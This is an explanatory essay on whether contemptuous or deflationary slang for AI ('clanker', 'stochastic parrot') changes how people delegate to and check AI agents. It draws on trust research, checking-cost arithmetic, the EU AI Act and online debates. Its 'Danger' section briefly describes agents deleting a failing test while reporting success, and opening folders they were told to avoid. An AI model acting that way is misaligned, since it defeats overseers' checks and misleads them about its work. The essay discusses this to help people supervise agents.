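# How Derisive and Deflationary Words for AI Affect Trust, Delegation and Oversight

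## The words in question and what supervising an AI agent involves

Deflationary slang for artificial intelligence is informal language that presents AI as less capable, less mind-like or less worthy than other descriptions do. Familiar examples are "clanker", "stochastic parrot" and "glorified autocomplete". Some people who use these words also give work to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps with limited human input. Does a user who calls an agent a "clanker" check its work too little, too much, or as much as before?

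No known experiment has tested the effects of these words, so the answer has to come from related evidence, such as experiments on names and warnings and studies of how people monitor automated systems. A person who has contempt for a machine may read every line it produces, but may also think it too weak to break anything and stop checking its work.

### Insults and descriptions

A derogatory label, such as "clanker," is a word that mainly expresses contempt for AI. Somebody who shouts it at a delivery robot isn't claiming anything about how often the robot goes to the wrong door. A deflationary description, such as "stochastic parrot" or "just autocomplete," is a phrase speakers use to claim that AI does little. Calling a chatbot "just autocomplete," for example, means that it does the same job as the word suggestions on a phone keyboard, only more of it, and that claim can be true or false.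 Some phrases can be used either way, as when "it's just a parrot" is a sneer from one speaker and a lesson in linguistics from another. The distinction still matters because a belief about how a system works can change how often a person expects it to fail, whereas contempt can leave that expectation unchanged.

The science fiction writer William Tenn used "clanker" for film robots as early as 1958, but the present usage comes from Star Wars. Axios' *Clankers* traces it to *Republic Commando*, a 2005 video game, and to the later series *The Clone Wars*, in which soldiers use it for the robots they fight. Fans kept using the word on internet forums for two decades. The linguist Adam Aleksic, interviewed for NPR's *It's 2025, the year we decided we need a widespread slur* (2025), remembered posts from January 2025 in which people said they needed a slur for AI. By July, people were using "clanker"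 as that slur. In a popular video from that month, a man and a woman shout it at a delivery robot stopped on a patch of grass as they drive past. People soon applied it to software such as ChatGPT as well, and Ruben Gallego, a US senator, used it to promote a bill that would let callers to customer service lines reach a human.

What were these people complaining about? One July post that Axios quotes, with more than 200,000 likes, is about phoning customer service and having a clanker pick up. The caller objects to getting a machine at all. Whether the machine would have answered correctly does not come into it. Axios also found people who feared for their jobs, and that fear sits awkwardly with a low opinion of what the machines can do. So it would be a mistake to read "clanker" as shorthand for "unreliable". Aleksic even thinks the insult flatters its target, since speakers must first raise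 a machine to the level of a person before they can dehumanise it. If Aleksic is right, "clanker" makes AI seem less worthy and more mind-like at once. (Whether it counts as a slur is a separate dispute; Axios prefers "derogatory".)

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) coined "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the costs and risks of ever larger language models. Language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text which words tend to follow which. The paper was notorious before it was published because Timnit Gebru had left Google in a dispute over it. "Stochastic" means randomly determined. The paper defines a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning".

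Bender and Gebru's team based the definition partly on how people read. People understand one another by modelling each other's beliefs and intentions, even when reading a text by someone they have never met. The team argued that a language model has learned only from the form of language and has no intentions for a reader to recover, so the coherence a reader finds in its text comes from the reader. They therefore worried that fluent text invites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output of automated systems. Their example was a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". They feared that a longer and more fluent mistranslation would be even harder to notice.

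The phrase thus began as a warning against over-reliance. Emily Bender told Tech Brew (2021) that the metaphor was about people "not being fooled" by well-formed English. Bender went further in a later lecture, which The Student Life covered in *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. She said that a model's output is correct "just by chance" when it is correct, and that one might as well consult a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers.

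That claim is much stronger than the one in the paper and does not follow from it. A pocket calculator gets its sums right without understanding anything. The paper was about models such as BERT and GPT-3, and developers have since trained models further to follow instructions and favour accurate answers. The agents of 2026 often complete a day's worth of working software, which they could not do by chance. The word "parrot" is useful if it teaches people that a model can be fluent even when it is wrong, but people who conclude that the model is usually wrong have a bad estimate and could supervise it badly as a result.

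### Sorting the words by target

The slang also differs in what it disparages: the system, the thing the system made, or the person who used it.

| Target | Examples | What the speaker means |
|---|---|---|
| The system | clanker, wireback, stochastic parrot, glorified autocomplete | The machine deserves contempt, or does less than it seems to |
| Its output | slop | This text, image or code is cheap and bad |
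| Its user | slopper, botlicker | This person leans on AI for everything, or fawns on it |

Of these words, "slop" is the most closely tied to checking, because calling a report slop fairly requires having read some of it, although people also use the word for anything they suspect a machine made. Other words insult the people who use AI. "Botlicker", a pun on "bootlicker", describes no property of any AI system, but it stigmatizes using one. An employee who dreads the name may avoid agents, or may use one and keep quiet about it. Keeping quiet makes oversight harder, because it is hard to ask a colleague to look over an agent's work without admitting that an agent did it.

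### Trust, reliance, delegation and vigilance

In everyday talk people use "trust" for several things that researchers measure separately.

- Trust, in the narrow sense, is the attitude that a system will do what one needs of it. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire.
- Reliance is acting on a system's output. It shows in behaviour.
- Delegation is handing a task or a decision to a system.
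- Vigilance is continued attention to a system's work. Researchers count the checks a person makes, track where the person looks, or record how many faults the person detects.

Suppose a company has changed its bank, and 600 customer files contain the old payment details. The office manager thinks the company's AI agent is a dumb clanker and would give it two points out of seven on a trust questionnaire. But the invoices go out on Monday and the alternative is editing the files by hand, so she delegates the job to the agent, which can finish it overnight. On Monday she relies on its work by sending invoices from the edited files, without opening any of them first. Her distrust is sincere, but it hasn't changed what she does. A colleague would give the same agent six points out of seven, yet he opens forty files because he checks everybody's work, including his own. Anyone who used their trust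 scores to judge how well they supervise the agent would rank them in the wrong order.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's reliability. If the agent gets 97 files in 100 right, the manager's two points are badly calibrated. Correcting her opinion would not, by itself, get her to open a file.

Suppose everybody in the office had instead called the same agent "the assistant", and the manager had then checked fifty files. If all the other facts were the same, the wording alone would have changed her behaviour. Psychologists call this a framing effect, and researchers would have to demonstrate one to show that slang changes supervision. Finding that people who say "clanker" check more or less than people who don't would not be enough, because the two groups may have differed before one of them picked up the word.

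### Checking too little, checking too much, and refusing to delegate

Under-supervision means leaving out checks that would have been worth their cost. Over-supervision means making checks that cost more than they save. Both definitions compare a check with its price, and a little arithmetic shows how. Let *p* be the chance that a file contains an error, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the time lost if the error gets through, and *c* the time that a check takes. Checking a file pays when

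*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches nine errors in ten, and an error that reaches a customer takes three hours to fix. Checking then saves time overall if more than about 1.2% of the files are wrong. If the agent gets 3% wrong, the office manager has 18 bad files. Checking all 600 would take her 20 hours and save her about 49, so skipping the check is under-supervision. If the agent gets only 0.2% wrong, there is about one bad file in the set, and a full check would be over-supervision because the same 20 hours would save her only about three.

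She did the same thing in both cases and only the error rate changed, so a count of checks alone can't show whether someone checks enough. An experiment might find that people open fewer files after hearing an agent called a parrot, but the experimenter can't tell whether they now check too little unless the experiment set how often the agent is wrong and how much harm a mistake does.

Both quantities change outside the laboratory. Error rates fall as models improve, so a checking routine that suited an agent two years ago may be wasteful today. Meanwhile, people give agents more access, so an error can do more harm, such as a wrong payment rather than a clumsy sentence in a draft. A sensible manager would open a few dozen files at random rather than all or none, check the largest customers' files whatever the sample showed, and then decide what else to check. When people fail to check, the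 reason tends to be habit more often than calculation. Automation complacency, the poor monitoring of an automated system that usually works, is a well-known cause of under-supervision.

Refusing to delegate differs from both under-supervising and over-supervising an agent, because a user who never gives the agent a job has no work to check. The user loses whatever help the agent would have given, which is a lot if the agent is good and nothing if it is useless. Researchers who confuse refusal with supervision can draw badly wrong conclusions. Suppose contempt for "clankers" drives the most sceptical people in an office away from agents. The remaining users will be more trusting on average, so the average number of checks per user may fall even though none of them has changed how often they check. An experiment that requires every participant to use the agent avoids this problem but cannot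 measure refusal.

### What overseers do, and what European law will ask of them

By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, working alone or in large teams. They edit files, run programs, search the web and send email through accounts the user connects. They still make mistakes. Supervising an agent therefore takes longer than reading a chatbot's answer. The user decides beforehand what the agent may access, approves or refuses steps while it runs, stops it if something looks wrong, and afterwards reviews what it changed.

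Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act writes a version of this job into law for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood in late July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. They must also be free to disregard or reverse the output, and able to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the setting. The article fixes a number of checks only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody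 acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Most office agents fall outside these rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists high-risk uses, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. An agent that updates payment details is not on the list, but it would be if the company used it to rank job applicants.

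Article 14 does not bind anyone yet, either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* recounts that the duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, until an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU law already regulates. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and that the first standard for high-risk systems came out only in October 2026.

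Once the rules apply, providers will have to make it possible for overseers to be aware of automation bias. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, will have to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, criticises the emphasis on providers for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. The way colleagues talk about a system is arguably part of that context, and providers do not control it.

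Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not the opposite bias, in which an overseer wastes hours on needless checks or dismisses sound output out of contempt. Yet it also calls for overseers to properly understand a system's "capacities and limitations", and an overseer who knows the system only as a "parrot" understands, at best, its limitations.

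## What theory predicts: more checking, less checking, or no change

An overseer who thinks of an AI agent as a "parrot" or a "clanker" might check its work more than, less than, or as much as a colleague who doesn't. Each outcome has a decent argument for it, and the arguments rest on different guesses about what the overseer infers from the word.

- Competence: the user expects the agent to make mistakes, so she delegates less and checks more.
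- Danger: the user thinks the agent cannot plan or deceive, so she looks for blunders but not for deliberate rule-breaking.
- Responsibility: the user thinks a machine cannot answer for anything, which leaves her answerable, so she checks.
- No effect: the user learns nothing about the agent's reliability, because the word only shows whose side the speaker is on.

More than one of these predictions can be true of the same person. A programmer's low opinion of an agent may lead them to read every line of its code for bugs but never check what it did with the company's passwords.

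### From a word to a check

Slang can change supervision only if it first changes what people believe or feel. Lee and See described the steps from belief to behaviour in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people come to rely on machines such as autopilots and industrial controllers. They too define trust as an attitude, held when the outcome is uncertain and people stand to lose. Beliefs shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances permit. An operator who trusts a system may still not use it if there is no time to set it up.

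Lee and See are mainly concerned with calibration. Trust that exceeds a system's abilities leads to misuse, as when pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over while it crashed their Airbus A320. Trust that falls short leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Lee and See also want trust to have resolution, so that it rises and falls with a system's capability, and specificity, so that it attaches to particular functions and moments. Slang seems poorly suited to conveying either. People use "clanker" for both a delivery robot stuck on a lawn and an agent that rewrites payment software, and they kept using the word as the agents got much better. First-hand experience can correct a blanket opinion, though. Operators of simulated plants who saw one automatic controller fail did not lose trust in a similar controller that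 worked independently of it.

People base their beliefs about a system on what it has done, how it works and why its designers built it, and they infer some of these from others. "Stochastic parrot" is a claim about how a system works, so a hearer who concludes that the system must often be wrong is inferring how well it performs from that claim.

Hearsay can also change how people respond to a machine. People respond more slowly to alarms that have often proved false, but Lee and See cite an experiment by Bliss and colleagues in which gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this delay. However, that gossip was about how often the alarms were wrong, which a word like "clanker" doesn't specify.

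### Competence: expecting errors

A user who thinks an agent is stupid will give it less to do and check its work closely. Lee and See report part of this pattern in process control, where operators with little trust in an automatic controller and high confidence in themselves tend to use manual control.

Whether a low opinion leads to more checking depends on what the user believed before. As with the customer files, checking an action is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of a fault, *d* is the chance of catching it, *L* is the loss if it gets through, and *c* is the effort of checking. For illustration, suppose a check takes one minute and finds four faults in five, and a missed fault wastes an hour. Checking is then worthwhile if *p* is above 1 / (0.8 × 60), or about 2.1%.

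Suppose the agent gets 3% of its actions wrong. Each check saves 1.44 minutes on average and takes one minute. A user who knows the true rate checks, and so does a user who thinks the agent is a clanker that botches one action in ten, so the contempt doesn't change how much the user checks. But a user who thinks too highly of the agent and puts the rate at 1% under-supervises it, skipping the checks and losing more than seven hours over 1,000 actions.

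Contempt changes behaviour when it pushes a user's estimate past the threshold for checking. If colleagues' talk of clankers raises her estimate from 1% to 5%, she starts checking and benefits, even though 5% is also wrong. If the agent's true rate is only 0.5%, the same talk makes her waste about three-quarters of a minute on every action.

In practice, a reviewer can check a draft for two minutes or for twenty. Lijo (2026) models this in *Counting the Bandages*, where the chance of finding an error grows with the time spent looking. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and wastes ten hours if it gets through. Suppose more than about 8.5% of drafts contain an error. A worker who thinks errors are ten times as common as they are spends about 11.5 extra minutes on each draft, but catches more errors, so the net loss is only seven minutes. A worker who thinks errors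 are a tenth as common as they are spends about 12 fewer minutes on each draft, but misses more errors, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Lijo advises anyone who must be wrong about a model to be wrong "in the paranoid direction".

Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewers checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. They also tended to check everything or nothing, switching close to the break-even point. But the reviewers were language models whose prompts spelled out the costs, and few office workers are given that information.

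Not every cost model ties checking to reliability in this way. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated how often people in a flight simulation should look at an automated task while doing other tasks, and the best rate was the same however reliable the automation was.

The weak point of the competence prediction is that sceptics may do the work themselves instead of delegating it and checking the result. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a job by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. Small differences between workers can change which option is best. When workers believe that the AI succeeds 60% of the time but the true rate is 65%, more of them do the job by hand. A slightly low opinion of the AI could therefore reduce delegation rather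 than increase checking.

Refusing to use an agent also helps keep the user's opinion of it from changing. Lee and See describe a loop in which people don't use a system they distrust, so they see little of what it can do and their trust has no chance to grow. Breaking the loop takes a lot of evidence, which a user who refuses to use the agent can't collect. By Lijo's calculation, a user would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors before being 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, the level at which checking is no longer worthwhile in the example.

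### Suspicion without better discernment

A suspicious reviewer isn't necessarily a good one. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analysed oversight with signal detection theory, a branch of psychology about how people detect signals in noise. The theory separates sensitivity and criterion, two things that everyday talk of "being careful" treats as one. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias (2026)* defines sensitivity as the ability to tell signal from noise, and the criterion as how much evidence a person wants before acting.

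Suppose, again for illustration, that an agent takes 1,000 actions, 30 of them faulty. A reviewer flags every action that looks wrong enough to pass a threshold. On average, faulty actions look 1.5 standard deviations worse than sound ones, and this difference is the reviewer's sensitivity. A neutral reviewer sets the threshold midway between the average sound action and the average faulty one. A suspicious reviewer is equally sensitive but sets it half a standard deviation lower.

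| Reviewer | Sensitivity | Faults caught, out of 30 | Sound actions flagged, out of 970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.5 | 23 | 220 |
| Suspicious | 1.5 | 27 | 389 |
| More discerning | 2.0 | 27 | 220 |

A more suspicious reviewer catches about four more faults and raises 169 more false alarms. If a missed fault wastes an hour, the extra suspicion saves time only when the reviewer can settle each extra flag within about 75 seconds. A more discerning reviewer finds the same 27 faults with no extra false alarms.

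Contempt for a machine could plausibly make people quicker to suspect errors, but it is hard to see how it would make them better at telling errors from correct answers. A deflationary description might help with that. Someone who has learned that a language model can invent a source in perfect prose may stop judging its answers by their style and start looking up the sources. They would then detect errors more accurately because of the explanation that came with the phrase.

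The right amount of suspicion also depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. In the model from *Beyond AI advice (2026)*, people who are about as accurate as the AI do best with no bias for or against its advice. When the AI is more accurate, they do better with a bias towards accepting it. A habit of rejection that helped someone using a weak system will therefore hurt their results as the system improves.

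*Automation bias in the AI Act* warns that measures against over-trust could lead overseers to discount sound output, and that the Act gives providers a reason to design for that. But it also suggests that too much correction may suit the purpose of human oversight better than too little, because it keeps the decision with a person, even if that person makes some errors.

### Danger: looking only for blunders

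People who think of an agent as autocomplete will probably expect its failures to be slips, such as a wrong figure or a missing file. But an agent can also break rules. If it cannot get a program through a test, it might delete the test and report that everything passes. It might open a folder that the user had told it to leave alone. Reading the finished work is a good way to find slips, but it can easily miss rule-breaking. To find that, the user has to check the record of what the agent did rather than trust its summary.

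Suppose that one action in 1,000 breaks a rule and wastes 10,000 minutes, about a month of one person's working time, and that a separate check would catch 30% of these violations. The check saves 0.001 × 0.3 × 10,000 = 3 minutes on average, so it is worth making if it takes one minute. Someone who thinks an agent can't do such things puts *p* at zero and skips the check, however large the loss would be. The same person may believe that 10% of actions contain a slip and read every line, so she would seem vigilant to an observer who counted her checks.

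Experience won't correct her quickly, because at these rates a user would make more than 3,000 checks, on average, before one caught anything. Catches this rare also mean that nobody can be sure of the 0.1%. If the true rate is below about one in 3,000, she is right to skip the one-minute check.

Kelsey Piper attacked this kind of reassurance in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. Piper argues that phrases such as "stochastic parrot" and "spicy autocomplete" sound like technical knowledge and let readers dismiss both the industry's promises and the warnings that AI systems might act against human interests. To show what a pure text predictor does, Piper asked an old one, GPT-2, who was president in 1880. It continued the sentence with invented history. Later models answer such questions because of their further training. While drafting the article, Piper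 also had Claude modify a video game, find the cause of a crash from a screenshot and fix it.

A reader commented below the article that all these models still predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and that further training only changes how likely each token is. That fairly describes how the models produce text, but it doesn't help someone decide what to check. A program can write a plan one token at a time, including a plan to get around a rule, and if it is connected to tools, it can turn that plan into a series of commands.

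Other writers criticize complacency about AI more broadly. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, Mounk says that too many people are in denial about how much AI will change. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the political left has largely refused to engage with AI as either a threat or an opportunity. Both pieces are about public debate, where a columnist who dismisses AI loses little by being wrong. A user whose agent can delete the customer database has a pressing reason to reconsider.

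Others think inflated language does more harm. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objects to headlines about AI models that "Lie, Cheat and Plot Murder" because they imply that software has intentions of its own. Newport, in *When it Comes to AI*, accepts that the technology carries risks but asks for cool-headed responses instead of "pre-modern thinking". The phrase "stochastic parrot" began as a warning and did not imply that AI was harmless. Bender (2024) recalls that the paper behind it also covered how such systems reproduce oppression from their training data.

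Inflated language could also damage supervision. A reader who thinks a model understands its work may accept its explanations too easily, and one who is watching for it to scheme may overlook a misplaced decimal point. But these writers argue from examples, and none of them measured what readers then checked. The two sides also agree more than they admit. A writer can say, without calling an agent conscious or wicked, that it may carry out a long series of steps its user forbade.

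The danger prediction has two weak points. First, it assumes that users with a higher opinion of AI check separately for rule-breaking. Perhaps hardly anyone does, in which case slang couldn't reduce those checks by much. Second, "clanker" may work differently from "autocomplete". In *Star Wars*, clankers are enemy soldiers, and someone who talks about an agent as an enemy might be quick to suspect it of treachery.

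### Responsibility: Ronacher's case for "clanker"

Armin Ronacher is a programmer who created Flask, a widely used tool for building websites. In May 2026 he wrote a blog post that used "clanker" where others would have written "agent". Some readers on the forum Hacker News took the word as a slur, and one compared it to the worst racial slurs. In *Clanker* (2026), Ronacher explained what he had meant.

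Ronacher objects to the word "agent". In ordinary speech, an agent is somebody who acts on another person's behalf, makes decisions and can take the blame for them. He says programmers use the word for a language model with some tools, a prompt and a "boring tool loop". In his view, the agency belongs to the person using the system and the organisation that deployed it, so you are at fault if the machine deletes your database. He likewise considers himself responsible if his coding tool opens a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) or floods a project with spam.

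Ronacher worries that human-sounding language lets people say "the agent decided" and lose track of who should have stopped the agent. He admits that he slips into such language too, and that even saying "please" to a model makes him wonder how rational people are in dealing with one. He likes "clanker" because it sounds mechanical and classes the system as a tool again.

He has a second reason for wanting cold language. Strangers write to him after long conversations in which chatbots praised and expanded their ideas. Some write because the chatbot named him as someone who could help. He finds some of these letters distressing and sees signs in them of what people call AI psychosis. He hopes colder language would remind users that there is nobody on the other side of the conversation.

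Ronacher's views don't come from a low opinion of what the systems can do. He calls them "dumb (but truly fascinating) token predictors", but he uses them every day, builds products with them and finds them "astonishingly useful". He also takes the public's hostility to AI seriously, and mentions people whose work has been copied and open-source maintainers overwhelmed by machine-made slop. He would rather people worried about these people than about a model's feelings.

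Ronacher rejects the comparison with racism, which he describes as something humans do to humans. A compiler isn't humiliated when a programmer swears at it, and he thinks debates about model welfare risk giving models a status they should not have. In his view, people should draw the line elsewhere if future systems can suffer and carry responsibility, but that possibility doesn't turn today's machines into people.

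Yet Ronacher also thinks other people are spoiling the word "clanker". Some online sketches about clankers borrow the imagery of slavery and segregation and use anti-Black stereotypes, making the robot a prop for acting out racism towards humans. He wants no part in that. He says that if people come to associate the word mainly with those jokes, it will be impossible to defend and he will find another. He cares more about the boundary between responsible humans and machines than about what people call the machines.

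The argument predicts closer supervision only if people who accept that the machine cannot take the blame then go on to check its work. Ronacher doesn't claim that the word makes him check more, and his essay has no figures on this. Lee and See offer some indirect support by describing a study by Lewandowsky and colleagues, in which people running a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand over control of a pump. Some could hand it to an automatic controller, and others to what they believed was another operator but was really the same controller. Their decisions depended more on trust when they thought they were dealing with a machine. One explanation is that people feel solely responsible when they work with a machine but share the responsibility when they work with a person. If so, the user of an agent that everybody treats as a colleague might feel less responsible. But the study was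 about handing over control, and checking may not follow the same pattern.

People who are answerable for mistakes also differ in how much they lose by them. Ronacher publishes code under his own name, so a mistake in it harms him considerably. An employee may be answerable on paper but lose very little. Huang and colleagues show that a worker in this position can rationally check less than the employer would like, without any bias or false belief. In the earlier example, a missed fault wasted 60 minutes. If the checker loses only 20 of them, a one-minute check saves that person about half a minute on average, so skipping it is sensible. With a 3% error rate, checking is worthwhile for the checker only if they would lose at least 42 of the 60 minutes.

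An employer who wants somebody to blame could use the same language, calling its system a mere tool and naming one employee as its overseer without changing anything else. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human to an automated decision does not in itself produce better outcomes, and that the human should not be there to deflect accountability.

Ronacher likens AI systems to a compiler, a car and a power drill. Programmers accept responsibility for what their compiler produces, but almost none of them read it. People seldom inspect the work of tools they find boring, because such tools are reliable. A user who comes to see an agent as ordinary machinery may therefore feel more responsible for its work but expect to find fewer faults in it.

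### No effect: allegiance without a belief

People may use "clanker" without forming any view of how well AI works, just as football supporters insult the other team without judging how well it plays. Some evidence suggests that people use such words to mark which group they belong to. If the word doesn't change any of the four quantities in the checking rule, a sensible user will check as much as before.

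Ronacher's case fits this prediction better than the competence one. He calls his AI agents "clankers," as do people who want the machines gone, but he uses agents every day. His views on who is to blame when they fail would be a much better guide to how he supervises them than his choice of word.

Even a sincere attitude can predict behaviour badly. Lee and See cite a study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people whose questionnaire scores suggested complacency detected 53.4% of automation failures, while the others detected 18.7%. If a questionnaire about trust in machines can be wrong about who monitors them well, an insult may not predict monitoring at all.

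But this prediction fits the person who says the word better than the person who hears it. A trainee who has no experience with the agent, but whose whole team calls it a "clanker", may assume the word sums up the team's experience. Lee and See think that a person's general inclination to trust matters most while a situation is ambiguous, and matters less as the person gets to know the system. They also think that feelings influence analysis more than analysis influences feelings. If they are right, contempt could affect how the trainee reads a puzzling entry in the agent's records even if nobody has mentioned an error rate.

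Allegiance can also change delegation by itself. Someone who has spent months mocking "clankers" at lunch has a reason not to use one at her desk, whatever she privately thinks of its work.

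## Who says clanker, slop and stochastic parrot, and to what end

People who argue over the word "clanker" spend much of their time discussing what sort of person would say it. Mütt (2026), in *Enregisterment and AI-Conditioned Pejoratives*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, studied such arguments in 20 English-language media articles and 177 items from 22 Reddit communities. In linguistics, enregisterment is the process by which people come to associate certain words with a certain kind of speaker, as they already do with legal jargon or gamer slang. Mütt thinks this process has begun for insults about AI, although people still disagree about what the insults mean.

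Mütt started with 393 candidate Reddit items and dropped 102 duplicates, 65 items that were irrelevant, inaccessible or ethically unsuitable, and 49 in which people used one of the words without discussing it. A programmer's post saying "the clanker broke the build again" would belong with those 49. Of the 177 items left, 118 are arguments about the words, and the other 59 are memes, ranked lists and similar material that Mütt used for context. Mütt picked the items for their relevance and did not draw a sample, so we can't tell from the thesis how many people hold any of the opinions in it. The thesis covers people who argue about the vocabulary, and they may be quite unlike the people who simply use it.

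### Why "clanker" makes an odd slur

Mütt uses the philosopher Robin Jeshion's definition of a pejorative as a word that conventionally expresses contempt or some other negative evaluation, whether or not the speaker feels it. Its working definition of a slur, which draws on Jeshion and others, is narrower: a socially prohibited word that expresses contempt for people because they belong to a recognised group. If the contempt comes from convention, the word alone is weak evidence of what its speaker thinks. For example, a programmer may be fond of an agent and still use a contemptuous word for it, such as clanker.

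The linguist Geoffrey Nunberg argued that a slur can refer to exactly the same people as the neutral word does, but a hostile group uses it in place of that word, so anyone who chooses it takes that group's side. He also pointed out that the public and scholars began to group such words together as slurs only in the late twentieth century, during struggles over racism.

"Clanker" doesn't meet most of the standard definition of a slur. It expresses contempt, but for machines, which aren't people and have no history of subordination. It is also hardly prohibited, since a US senator has used it to promote a bill. But Nunberg's point about taking sides applies well. "Agent", "chatbot" and "clanker" can all refer to the same program, and a speaker who picks "clanker" reveals something about their own sympathies.

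People nonetheless treat "clanker" as though it were a slur, often as a joke. They write it with asterisks, call it the "C-word", or discuss who has a "pass" to say it. Journalists reinforced this idea. Mütt found that the headline and the text didn't match in 14 of the 20 articles. Thirteen of those headlines called the word a slur outright, and one asked whether it was. The text tended to use "slang" or "derogatory" instead, or to attribute the claim to someone else. Seventeen articles treated the word as a meme or cultural event, and thirteen mentioned fears about jobs.

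### Rules without a definition

Reddit users often start by arguing over whether "clanker" is a slur, then propose tests for what counts as one. One user proposed that a slur must target a group, accompany social violence and oppression, and concern something its targets can't easily change. The simplest objection to calling "clanker" a slur is that a robot has no feelings to hurt. Others reply that the robot's feelings don't matter, because the speaker is copying the way racists talk. Some add that AI might one day have feelings or rights, and that people shouldn't get used to treating it with contempt before then. One user compared "clanker" with "NPC" (non-player character), a video game term that became an insult only after years of use.

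Both sides in these disputes usually agree that today's robots take no offence and that "clanker" is an insult. They disagree about what the word "slur" ought to cover, so more facts wouldn't end the disputes. The philosophers Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, an argument that appears to be about what a word means but is actually about how people should use it.

Communities make rules about "clanker" without first settling whether it is a slur. A common position in Mütt's collection is that it isn't one but that people should avoid it anyway. Some would allow it in *Star Wars* forums, where it has a long history and a settled meaning, and discourage it elsewhere. Others say that groups opposed to AI shouldn't police their own members over something silly, and the reply is that silly things can turn dangerous. One poster asked whether the word was acceptable at work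 and whether saying it could lead to discipline. An employer could ban the word, but that wouldn't necessarily change what staff think of the AI agent.

One argument, which doesn't depend on the question of definition, is that talking this way makes the speaker worse. In its fullest form, the argument is that practising contempt on machines builds a habit that spreads to how one treats people, and that the practice is wrong even if nobody ever gets hurt. Mütt found that other users seldom answered this in detail, perhaps because the simple form amounts to telling somebody that they are being weird. The lack of detailed answers doesn't make the argument true. Psychologists would have to study whether insulting a chatbot makes people crueller to each other, because a collection of comments can't settle it.

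### What kind of person says it

Mütt offers evidence that users treat "clanker" as a sign of who is speaking. They associate words like "clanker" with anti-AI activists, *Star Wars* fans, "techbros", people who enjoy causing offence, and racists in disguise. Some embrace the word because they want to be seen as opponents of AI. Others have stopped using it for fear of looking racist, but say they are as worried about AI as ever and still want a word for it.

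Users who oppose AI fear that crude insults will make their side look bigoted or unserious, and users who like AI collect examples to prove that it is bigoted or unserious. One opponent of AI called "clanker" lame and complained that it made critics of the big technology companies sound out of touch. That discussion ended with speculation that AI companies had planted the word. Other users claim that hardly anyone says these words and that somebody is manufacturing the controversy.

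A Fox News headline announcing that "clanker" had arrived as an official slur for robots also pleased two rival groups, for reasons unrelated to how well any AI system works. Members of a *Star Wars* community celebrated because the media had fallen for their joke. People in another community took the headline as proof that they had succeeded in spreading the word for political ends.

This evidence supports the prediction that people can use "clanker" to show allegiance without expressing a belief about reliability, but it doesn't prove that they never express one. Mütt looked for arguments about the words themselves, and a remark such as "I call it a clanker because it keeps deleting my tests" might not have started one.

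### The charge that the jokes replay racism

In 2025 an X user posted a drawing, supposedly by their son, of a dejected *Star Wars* droid surrounded by insults such as "tin skin" and "oil slurper". Salon's *Is “clanker” a slur?* describes the argument that followed. One user called the meme "an excuse for white people to almost say slurs with plausible deniability". Another said the jokes were funny until you noticed how eager white people were to call anything a slur.

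The critics can point to "wireback", which copies an insult for Mexican immigrants, and "tinskin", which copies one for Native Americans. Mütt also records a variant of "clanker" that echoes the worst anti-Black slur, and Reddit users treat it as the point where the joke turns into plain racism. In her Prospect column *Is it okay to say clanker?* (2025), Sarah Ogilvie says that clanker videos also took on the format and tone of racist, homophobic and misogynist memes. People who invent slurs for robots as a game naturally draw on the slurs they already know.

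Defenders reply that "clanker" comes from *Star Wars* and has no human target, and that calling it a slur trivialises slurs against people. Some describe using it as resistance to corporations, and the linguist Nicole Holliday explained it as "punching up". The speakers aren't all white, either. In a TikTok sketch with 7.7 million views, a young Black man plays a father who coughs "clanker" into his fist when his daughter brings home a robot boyfriend.

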